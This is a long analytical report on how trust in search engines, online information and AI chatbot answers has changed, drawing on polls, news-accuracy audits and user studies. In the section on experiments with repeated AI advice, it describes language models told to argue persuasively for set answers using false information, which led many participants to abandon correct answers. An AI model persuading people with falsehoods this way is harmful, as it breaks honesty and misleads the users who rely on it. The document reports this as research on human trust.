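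Some of this trust may have depended on not knowing about paid results. Of the people who considered search engines fair, 33% had heard of paid results, compared with 55% of those who didn't consider them fair. These figures imply that about 59% of the people who knew about paid results still considered search engines fair, against 73% of those who didn't know. Even if ignorance caused this whole difference, telling everyone about paid results would only have reduced overall trust from 68% to about 59%.

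People may also misunderstand search engines more generally. *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017) suggests that users' confidence is associated with seeing search engines as purely technical systems, to which questions of bias don't apply. Someone with this view might know about the advertisements and still assume that the other results are neutral, although the company chooses the criteria for ranking them.

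Learning more about how search engines make money doesn't necessarily reduce trust in their fairness. By 2012, 59% of American internet users had noticed ads related to their recent searches or the sites they had visited, and 68% disliked such targeting, but users still called search engines fair at nearly the same rate as before. However, 45% of searchers in 2004 said they would stop using a search engine that wasn't clear about paid results, though given what the librarians found, many of them were probably already using one.

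### Clicking on the top result

Surveys of trust don't measure how much people rely on a search engine when they choose a link. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements and clicks of college students using Google, and moved less relevant links higher in some of the results. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries beneath them were less relevant than those further down. They looked more carefully at the altered results but were less successful at finding what they wanted.

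The students therefore responded to the worse results, but not enough to make up for them. Following the ranking was still a sensible habit. Reading ten summaries takes time, and if the top link is usually good enough, a busy person does well to click on it. The habit failed in the experiment because the order had been changed without the students' knowledge.

Users also struggle to learn how good a ranking is. According to *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a later eye-tracking study, they can only judge a search engine by the results they see. Someone who finds an adequate page on the first screen will never know if the best one is on the fifth, or missing altogether. The study's title suggests that users' reliance on rankings has weakened somewhat, but it hasn't disappeared. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) still lists the tendency to click by position rather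 than relevance among the main biases in how people search.

People can click on a highly ranked page without believing it. In the experiments in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a result's rank had no robust effect on how trustworthy people said it was, whether or not they had clicked on it. Glick and Seabright found that rank affects clicks partly because people have limited attention, but mainly because they rely on the search engine's reputation in place of each website's own. These findings are compatible if people trust the search engine to find relevant pages but not to find trustworthy ones.

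Convenience also plays a part. Many people stop at the first result that seems good enough, according to *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization* (2022). Such a person could tell a pollster that half of what search engines find is unreliable and still click the top link every time.

### Twenty years of falling trust in online information

Trust in online information in general fell, so it fits the popular belief even less well than trust in search engines does. Since 2000, the University of Southern California's Center for the Digital Future has asked American internet users how much of the information online is reliable. It later added questions about search engines and particular kinds of website. The table shows the percentage of users who answered "most" or "all".

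| Year of survey | Online information overall | Search engines | Sites the user visits regularly | Sites of established media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 55 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 58 | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 50 | – | 78 | 74 |
| 2006 | 56 | 64 | 83 | 77 |
| 2007 | 46 | 51 | 83 | 80 |
| 2010 | 40 | 50 | 78 | 75 |
| 2016 | 37 | 52 | 66 | 63 |
| 2018 | 32 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 25 | – | – | – |

Most of the figures up to 2010 come from the Center for the Digital Future's *The Digital Future Report 2011* (2011), and those for 2016 come from Lebo's *The 2017 Digital Future Report* (2017). Some differ from Cole's account of the series in a 2024 column. Cole gives 58% as the result of the first survey, but the annual reports show 55% in 2000 and 58% in 2001. Cole also says that trust fell by 15 points in the nine years to 2009, when it was about 40%, which fits a starting point of 55% but not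 58%.

Trust recovered to about 56% in 2006 and again to 43% in 2014, although Cole's column describes a steady decline. The column is the only source for the 2020 figure of 25%, because Center for the Digital Future's *Reports* lists no annual report after 2018. The figure is plausible, since trust had already fallen to 32% in 2018, according to Center for the Digital Future's *how much of the information on the Internet overall is generally reliable?* (2019).

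According to the text of the Center for the Digital Future's *The Digital Future Report 2008* (2008), 62% of users considered most or all search-engine information reliable in 2006, but the numbers in its chart add up to 64%, which is also the figure in later reports. That share fell sharply to 51% in 2007 and then hardly changed for nine years. Pew's 73% in 2012 is much higher, perhaps because the two surveys offered different answer options. The centre let people answer that "about half" of the information was reliable, and 37% did so in 2010.

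Many Americans who stopped trusting most online information still considered about half of it reliable. The share of Americans who held this view rose from 38% in 2000 to 51% in 2020, while the share who trusted little or none of it rose from 7% to 24%.

People can grow warier of what is on the web even as they become more familiar with it. The average user spent 9.4 hours a week online in 2000 and 23.6 hours in 2016. This increase doesn't show that people ignored their doubts, because much of that time went on email, shopping and films, which don't require much trust in online information.

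### Can experience raise trust while trust falls?

The American decline seems to conflict with Dutton and Shepherd's finding that experience shapes trust in the internet. Their British study measured experience using several indicators of people's proximity to the internet, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

Trust in online information can fall over many years even if experienced users are more trusting than newcomers in each of those years. The average American user had been online for 2.5 years in 2000 and 11.6 years in 2010. If each additional year of experience raised the share of people who trust online information by one percentage point, growing experience would have raised trust by about nine points over the decade. Trust actually fell by 15 points, so something else would have had to lower it by about 24.

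In the American surveys, the size of the gap between users and non-users depends on the question. In 2010, 48% of users and 28% of non-users said they had some or a lot of trust in the internet. When the centre asked how much online information was reliable, 40% of users and 38% of non-users said most or all of it. Experience may make people more comfortable with the internet without making them believe more of what they read there. The gap in general trust could also be a selection effect.

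The Center for the Digital Future compared people who were online for more than 24 hours a week in 2010 with those online for five hours or less. The heavy users were not more trusting in every respect.

| Source | Light users who trust most or all of it | Heavy users who trust most or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Government websites | 69% | 83% |
| Sites of established media | 70% | 78% |
| Search engines | 57% | 46% |
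| Social networks | 17% | 7% |

This is roughly what one would expect if experience taught people which sources deserve trust. Newspapers and government agencies probably do publish fewer errors than people on social networks, although the centre didn't measure their accuracy. Heavy users may also have differed from light users in education or age, which could explain some of the pattern.

The 2007 gap in trust between new and long-time internet users is larger but deserves less weight. New users were becoming rare by then, so the change from 2006 may reflect a small sample more than a real change of opinion. In 2006, 55% of people who had been online for 18 months or less trusted search engines, compared with 58% of people who had been online for more than ten years. In 2007, the figures were 76% and 49%. Newcomers' trust in government websites also jumped between the two years, from 49%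 to 74%.

### Why trust fell

Cole suggests that the early decline came partly from new kinds of people going online, but this can't explain all of it. About 67% of Americans used the internet in 2000 and 82% in 2010. If the original users had kept their opinions and none of the newcomers had trusted most online information, the figure would have dropped from 55% to 45%, but it dropped to 40%. (This ignores deaths and people who gave up the internet, but they would have to be very unusual to change the result much.) Newcomers are an even weaker explanation for the later fall, because few people were left to join.

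In the early years, Cole put more emphasis on experience. "People got burned," Cole said of the fall to 50% in 2003, according to MediaPost's *Web Surfers Increasingly Skeptical Of Information On Internet*. A year earlier, in CBS News' *Use, Distrust Of Web Grows*, Cole had called the growing scepticism healthy. On this view, users started out too trusting and learned from their mistakes. That fits the first few surveys quite well, although a change of a few points is not much larger than their three-point margin of error. It fits the following years less well, because trust in pages written by private individuals, where many people had presumably been burned, rose from 9% in 2003 to 15% in 2010.

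Trust in the sites of established media and government also held steady or rose over those seven years, while trust in online information as a whole fell from 50% to 40%. This could happen if people thought established organisations were producing a smaller share of the web. Suppose a user believes that 75% of the material published by established organisations is reliable, but only 15% of the material published by individuals. If each group produces half of the web, the user will consider 45% of it reliable. If individuals come to produce three quarters, the figure falls to 30%, even though the user's opinion of each group has not changed.

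This explanation is plausible because social media let many more people publish. In 2010 only 14% of users considered most or all of the information on social networks reliable, and 51% trusted little or none of it. The timing is less convincing, because the largest fall between consecutive surveys, from 56% in 2006 to 46% in 2007, came when social media were still fairly new to most Americans. Trust in search engines fell by 13 points in the same year, and it seems unlikely that they became so much less accurate so quickly. Some of that drop may have come from a change in the sample or the questionnaire.

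A changing mixture can't fully explain the decline in trust after 2010, because people also lost trust in the sites they knew best. Trust in regularly visited sites fell from 78% in 2010 to 66% in 2016, even though people can stop visiting a site they distrust. This is among the clearest evidence in the series against the strong form of the popular belief. It isn't conclusive, because the sites people visited in 2016 often differed from those they visited in 2010 and probably included more social networks.

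Americans may have come to trust online information less because it became less reliable, in which case they were right to be warier. Nobody seems to have tested this by checking a random sample of web pages every year. Even if the average page became less reliable, the pages people read might not have, since search engines and habit lead them to a small part of the web.

Cole now puts most weight on the loss of professional news and the spread of misinformation, and thinks falling trust helps explain America's political polarisation. Political division could also make people suspicious of what they read, which would fit the fall in trust in established media's sites from 75% in 2010 to 63% in 2016. But Lebo reports that this figure had been below 70% for four years in a row by 2016, so the decline began well before that year's presidential campaign. Trust in government websites also fell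 much less, from 79% to 74%. If Americans had become suspicious of anything connected with politics, one would expect these sites to have lost at least as much trust as newspapers.

The British surveys give some support to a national explanation. Between 2003 and 2011 the average rating of online information rose slightly in Britain, while trust fell in the United States. British and American users read many of the same websites, so if content had become worse, trust should have fallen in both countries. However, the British researchers changed their rating scale in 2009, and their question differed from the American one, so the trends may have diverged less than they appear to.

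## Surveys of trust in AI answers

Americans seem to have grown less wary of answers from AI chatbots while losing trust in the web. The share of American adults who lacked confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. But more Americans now expect AI to harm society than did a year earlier, so whether the public is becoming more or less sceptical of AI depends on the survey question.

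### Confidence in the answers

Both figures come from *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. USAFacts, a non-partisan publisher of government data, funded the poll. The table shows how confident people were that information from AI is reliable and factual.

| Survey | Adults interviewed | Extremely or very confident | Somewhat confident | Not very or not at all confident |
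|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,017 | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| July–August 2024 | 1,019 | 5% | 30% | 64% |
| July–August 2026 | 1,036 | 9% | 41% | 49% |

The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. If the 2024 survey had about the same margin, the margin for the change between them is roughly six points, so a fall of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But "somewhat confident" gained 11 points, while the two more confident answers gained only four between them. Someone who is somewhat confident in a chatbot may still check what it says about a medicine.

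The 2024 and 2026 questions match closely, though perhaps not exactly. AP-NORC gives the wording in both years as "information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results", but USAFacts' *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) omits the first comma. With the comma, people could take "search results" to include ordinary ones, which they trust more. AP-NORC notes many other wording changes between the two surveys but none to this question, so the two reports probably just printed it differently. The 2023 question was narrower and asked only about chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat.

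Answers to related questions moved in the same direction. The share of adults who think that results from AI chat programs are rarely or never based on facts fell from 51% to 41%, although the 2026 version of the question named ChatGPT and Claude as examples. The share who trust chatbots little or not at all for information about the government fell from 81% to 71%. That is still the highest share for any of the 15 sources on AP-NORC's list, which includes social media, businesses and the president.

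Trust in national television news stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, and the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what federal agencies say about the government fell from 18% to 11%. The rise in trust in AI answers was therefore not part of a general rise in trust.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that Americans' trust in AI-generated information changed little while their use of AI for research grew. In April 2025, 22% said people can trust such information almost all or most of the time, and in March 2026, 21% did. The share who said "hardly ever" rose from 24% to 27%. Over the same 11 months, the share of adults who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

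The two polls may both be right. Quinnipiac's first survey came eight months after AP-NORC's 2024 survey, so most of the fall in wariness could have happened in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) fits this timing. It found that half of American adults had little or no trust in information from AI in November 2025, almost the same share as AP-NORC found nine months later with a different question. Quinnipiac's answer options may also miss small changes, since someone who went from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" could easily have said both times that they trust AI "only some of the time".

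### Expected harm to society

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. But the new wording seems unlikely to account for a rise of 16 points.

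In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
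| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Older people are more often unsure, which explains part of the gap between young and old. Among people who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect, which narrows the gap from 13 points to eight.

These surveys do not show that using chatbots makes people pessimistic. Asian Americans use them even more than young adults do (70%), but only 24% of them expect a negative effect on society. NORC compared people by how often they use AI in their personal lives and found that 66% of daily users expect it to make society better, compared with 19% of people who never use it. Young adults are probably pessimistic for some reason other than chatbot use, such as worry about finding work. NORC also found that 55% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from AI, slightly more than the 50% of all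 adults.

Views of AI's effect on society have also changed more than trust in its accuracy. The share of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI will do more to hurt than help society over the next ten years rose from 44% in September 2025 to 52% in the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in under a year, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, while trust in the information it provides hardly changed. People can reasonably become more worried about AI without trusting its answers less, since an assistant that answers more questions correctly may be a bigger threat to their jobs.

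Answers to questions that ask only about trust in "AI" probably reflect some of these worries. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans do not trust AI much or at all, nine points more than AP-NORC found six months later for information from AI.

This may also explain why a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, seems to contradict AP-NORC. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust in AI had fallen as more people adopted it. But the study measured willingness to trust AI systems in general, including whether they are safe and ethical, while AP-NORC asked only whether the information is reliable. The study also appeared in 2025, so it covers an earlier period, and AP-NORC found no gain in confidence between 2023 and 2024 either.

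### The gap between users and non-users

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. About 10% of people in its international survey get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier.

If chatbot use grows from 10% to 50% of people and nothing else changes, including the quality of the answers, the effect on overall trust depends on why users trust chatbots more than non-users do. If using chatbots makes people trust them, overall trust will rise. If people instead use chatbots because they already trust them, the gap is a selection effect and overall trust will stay the same.

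| Situation | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Trust overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with 10% using chatbots for news | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% use them, and new users come to think like current ones | 44% | 17% | 30.5% |
| 50% use them, nobody changes their mind, and new users are typical non-users | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% use them, nobody changes their mind, and the most trusting non-users join first | 39% | 0% | 20% |

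The second row is the average of 44% and 17%. In the last two rows, overall trust can't rise because nobody has changed their mind.

A survey of users alone could mislead. If the most trusting people join first and using chatbots doesn't change anyone's trust, trust among users drops only from 44% to 39%, and a pollster could easily mistake this for new users learning to trust chatbots.

The same reasoning applies to the American polls. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. The average for everyone who uses AI at least occasionally is about 68%, 48 points higher than for people who never do. If experience explains this whole gap, which is the most it could explain, the 16-point growth in chatbot use that Pew found between 2024 and 2026 should reduce wariness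 by about eight points (16 × 0.48). That is half of the fall that AP-NORC measured, so people who already used AI in 2024, or who still don't, must also have become less wary.

Quinnipiac's results are harder to reconcile with a large effect of experience. The 14-point rise in the use of AI for research should have raised trust by nearly seven points, but trust did not rise. Quinnipiac counts only people who trust AI at least most of the time, a stricter standard than NORC's "some trust", so the expected rise is probably smaller than seven points, though it should still be above zero.

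Surveys also provide direct evidence of selection. Most non-users in Pew's survey gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using chatbots, along with lack of interest and privacy concerns. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. It suggests that people choose to get news from a chatbot but often come across it on social media by accident, so trust matters more to whether they use a chatbot.

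NORC interprets its own figures differently, suggesting that trust and use reinforce each other. That is plausible, but its survey measured trust only once. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* adds another reason for caution, as it found that trust was much more strongly associated with how well people rated their own understanding of AI (a coefficient of 0.69) than with how often they used it (0.31). People who feel at ease with technology may both use AI more and trust it more.

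### Panels and survey experiments

Two studies drew participants from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel run by the University of Southern California. Each study measured trust only once.

Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, analysed a 2024 survey of 10,035 adults, 15% of whom would trust an AI's diagnosis at least as much as a human expert's. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the odds of giving this answer were 90% higher among people who had used a chatbot, and 74% higher among people who had only heard of chatbots, than among people who had never heard of one. If 10% of those who had never heard of chatbots gave this answer, these odds would imply about 16% of those who had only heard of them and 17% of those who had used them.

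Using a chatbot therefore made little difference beyond knowing that chatbots exist. This looks more like selection or the effect of publicity than learning from experience. In a smaller part of the same study, however, 713 of the panel members read about an AI system that detects early signs of cervical cancer. Those who had used chatbots trusted it slightly more, but those who had only heard of chatbots did not. Both results concern medical AI, so they are weak evidence of whether people trust the chatbots they use.

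Learning more about AI doesn't necessarily lead people to trust it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 panel members to read short news items about either AI advances or other scientific advances. Each person read one item on language, one on medicine and one on dating, and said how much they trusted each advance.

People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations for medicine, 0.75 for language and 1.22 for dating. But the items differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, one group read about romances with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. People would probably trust these differently whatever they thought of AI. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so although it shows that people trust AI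 advances less than other advances, it doesn't show that reading about AI lowered their trust.

A minor result was that the difference in trust was about the same for people who knew a lot about AI as for people who knew little. If familiarity reduced distrust regardless of the technology's quality, well-informed people would probably have been less suspicious of the AI items. However, people rated their own knowledge, and they could have followed news about AI without using it.

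A panel study would survey the same people twice and compare those who started using chatbots in between with those who did not. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of 12,224 Americans surveyed twice, a year apart. It mainly examines which social groups adopt chatbots fastest, but its data could also show whether new users were already more trusting before they started. If they were, the gap in trust between users and non-users must be at least partly due to more trusting people being more likely to take up chatbots.

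Smaller studies that followed the same people suggest that trust rises at first and then becomes more varied. Shah and colleagues surveyed students learning to use GitHub Copilot. Immediately after first using the tool, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. During the following ten-day project, 39% gained trust and 37% lost it. Increases were significantly more common after first use than after the project, while decreases were significantly more common after the project. Students who had used Copilot before the course did not differ significantly from the others in how their trust changed.

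By the end of the project, more students agreed that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's. So some students seem to have formed a higher opinion of the tool's work while others found reasons to doubt it. This roughly fits the idea that people learn from the errors they notice, since programmers often find out quickly that code doesn't run.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that respondents considered AI clearly more reliable over time. They still objected to its use in academic theses, but accepted it for everyday and professional tasks. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated conversations, found that people rated a chatbot as more competent with each session.

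This evidence suggests that much of the gap in trust between users and non-users exists because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and that experience with AI adds to the gap. In the worked example, overall trust would then end up between 20% and 30.5%. Quinnipiac's flat trend suggests the lower half of that range, but only if the quality of the answers doesn't change.

### Whether the answers improved

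If AI answers became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, users had good reason to become less wary. The largest audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

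At least 45% of the answers had a significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common weakness. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source, cited one that did not support the claim, or made another serious sourcing error. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

The 45% can include correct answers that link to the wrong page, so it isn't the share of wrong answers. The 20% with significant inaccuracies is the closest figure to reliability as defined for the weather app, and would make *r* about 0.8 if minor inaccuracies don't count as errors.

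This figure applies only to news, and it varied with the question. Excluding problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing. Users who mostly ask about settled facts probably see fewer errors than the audit found. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. They told the assistants to use their own organisation's material where possible, which may have caused some of the problems with sources.

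The audit does contain evidence of improvement. A similar BBC study published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the later audit. This comparison covers two rounds by one broadcaster, so it is less precise than the full audit, but it makes a real improvement likely.

There seems to be no 2026 repeat of the audit, although the EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Companies have since replaced the models the audit tested, so its error rates are out of date. Benchmarks of factual accuracy are not a substitute, because they usually consist of questions chosen to be hard for AI, and scores on hard questions don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

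Wariness fell by 15 points between 2024 and 2026, and the answers improved for at least part of that time. These changes fit the view that trust follows reliability, and the fall in wariness may be partly justified. But they fit the strong form of the popular belief equally well.

Comparing assistants would be a better test. In the 2025 audit, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. If trust follows reliability, people who mainly used Gemini for news in 2025 should have been warier than people who mainly used Perplexity. AP-NORC asked about AI as a whole, so its results can't be used to compare the two groups.

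Users may not have noticed the improvement themselves. Only 20% of American adults told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate, and 42% said it is difficult. The share of errors they notice, *d*, is therefore probably low for many users, so they would have missed most of the errors in 2024 and most of the improvement since. They may instead have heard from friends or the news that chatbots had improved, or just got used to them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, their greater trust could be better grounded than before without being better justified.

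The assistants also gave users fewer visible reasons for doubt, because they declined to answer less often, and a refusal shows users that there are questions an assistant can't answer well. They declined 3% of questions in the BBC's first study but only 17 of 3,113, or about 0.5%, in the later audit.

Some people trust AI more than the audit's results justify for any of the assistants it tested. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Only 9% of Americans told AP-NORC they were extremely or very confident in information from AI. People may expect fewer errors when a chatbot summarises a text than when it answers a question from scratch, and the two countries may also differ.

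In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or somewhat under half of those users, said they always or often click through to the original source. Those who click through are more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news. These answers are self-reported, and some people may overstate how often they check.

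## Experiments on repeated use of AI assistants

Experimenters, unlike pollsters, can decide in advance when an assistant will be wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments, probably the most direct test so far of the strong form of the popular belief.

### An advisor that is always wrong

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong. The 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

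Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a large language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

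The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
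| 3, one-line hint | 103 students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 students | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI advisor | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure of. Participants with feedback relied less on an advisor that had been wrong before, while those without feedback relied on all three advisors about equally.

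Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Anyone who switched therefore gave up a correct answer. With feedback, the previously helpful advisor persuaded 67% of people, and the unhelpful one, which had been wrong four times in a row, persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

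Other students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but a good record increased reliance on them too, if students got feedback. This suggests that students mainly learned whether the advisor's answers were worth following, and didn't need to build a rapport with it.

Under the strong form, wariness falls with use, whether or not the source is reliable. With feedback, this was clearly false. Without feedback, the advisor's reliability made no difference, as the strong form predicts, but wariness did not fall over the five conversations in Experiment 2, where it was very low from the start.

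### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the advisor until it had built up a good record. In Experiment 1, however, the always-right advisor persuaded 80% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, and 95% in the fourth. Over the same conversations, the figure fell from 77% to 54% for the advisor that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. (The last of these began lower probably because these early questions were ones people felt sure about, which made false arguments harder to accept.)

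In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation, while human advisors persuaded 50%. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. The 83% may be a little too high for a fair comparison, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers corrected for this, in a comparison they had not planned in advance, the rise was significant, from 74% to 90%. A good record therefore probably increases reliance somewhat.

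One result also suggested that reliance grew without feedback. In Experiment 3, the always-right advisor persuaded 65% of people in the first conversation and 100% in the fourth. But the 100% figure was based on only 18 people, and the share fell to 38% in the fifth conversation, when the question was harder for people to change their minds on.

When people start with high expectations of an advisor, failures change those expectations more than successes do. A user who starts with a Beta(8,2) distribution expects the advisor to be right 80% of the time. Four successes raise this estimate to 86%, while four failures lower it to 57%. Participants may therefore have lost trust faster than they gained it without overreacting to errors.

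The participants' high initial trust doesn't show that newcomers to AI are trusting. They had not used this advisor before, but most had presumably used chatbots. They could have been wary of their first chatbot years earlier and become less so with use, in which case their initial trust in the advisor would be partly a result of familiarity.

### Doubting an answer but not its source

Participants noticed that some of the advisor's arguments were weak even without feedback. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, before any feedback, the advisor persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with a true claim and 57% of those who disagreed with a false one. But people who had resisted several false claims were just as willing to follow the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the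 advisor was unreliable.

That is a problem for the model of hidden errors, which assumes that users count every error they notice against the source. If they count only confirmed errors, the noticed share *d* is lower than the share they suspect, and the formula gives a correspondingly higher perceived reliability.

People were good at spotting false claims only when they already felt sure of the answer. Across the four experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more for people who were 50% confident. People who described themselves as experienced in physics, logic or probability were no better protected. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

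Even participants who knew that the advisor was bad often followed it. In Experiment 1, people with the always-wrong advisor rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. They could have done well by choosing the opposite of what it recommended. But feedback had also shown them that two of the four answers they had discussed earlier were wrong, even though they had felt sure of them. They felt unsure about the last question, so they may have trusted themselves even less.

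### How far the results apply

The evidence about what happens without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university. The adults in Experiment 4, who were recruited online and were 37 on average, all received feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and people might have resisted more if mistakes had carried consequences.

The advisor also differed from an ordinary assistant because it was trying to persuade people of answers somebody else had chosen. An assistant that makes an honest mistake might sound less sure or contradict itself, which would give users more clues that it was wrong. But it would be wrong much less than half the time, so users would have fewer errors to learn from.

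All five conversations took place in one session, and in Experiment 1 they lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a short record of known quality, but not what happens over months of use.

### Ten days, half an hour and four weeks

Some of the 71 programming students in Shah and colleagues' study changed their minds about GitHub Copilot twice. Of the students who trusted it more after the lecture, 49% gained further trust during the ten-day project and 40% lost some. Across the whole class, losing trust became more common with longer use, though slightly more students still gained trust than lost it.

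The average rise in trust came mostly from questions that have little to do with wariness. On a five-point scale, students' agreement that they understood Copilot well enough to predict its behaviour rose from 2.59 to 3.83 over the study. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15, which was not significant. Agreement that they believe Copilot's output even when they don't know for certain that it is correct rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.55, so on average students still disagreed.

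The students' explanations suggest that they were paying attention to results. Of the students who gained trust during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and 54% of those who lost trust mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of all students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do the parts it can't. One student had to find the right file after Copilot, which had access to the entire code base, repeatedly failed to.

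Trust grew more steadily in a writing experiment. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people who had recently used a language model to write an essay of at least 300 words within 30 minutes, with help from GPT-4.1. After each exchange, participants rated their trust in the model and their confidence that they could finish the essay alone. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per exchange on a seven-point scale. Participants averaged fewer than five exchanges, so this amounts to about half a point in total.

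But 76.5% of participants ended within a point of where they started, without a larger swing along the way. Another 15.6% gained two points or more. They had started at an average of 4.0, compared with 6.0 for the stable group, partly because nobody who starts at 6 can gain two points on a seven-point scale. Only three people lost two points or more.

An essay has no correct answer, so participants had little opportunity to catch the model in an error. Its fluent paragraphs were good evidence that it could help with an essay, but not that its facts were right. Participants' confidence in their own ability also fell by 0.115 points per exchange. A writer whose trust in a model rises while their self-confidence falls may come to rely on the model more than either change alone would suggest. The drivers, by contrast, came to trust faulty traffic information less than themselves.

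*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) is the longest of these studies and also the smallest. The researchers asked 27 young Swedes and Norwegians to use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, in their daily lives for four weeks in 2024. The participants answered open questions about it three times. Some found it more natural to use as the weeks passed and discovered new uses for it. Others became more critical as they noticed inaccuracies and advertising, or worried about what Snapchat did with their data.

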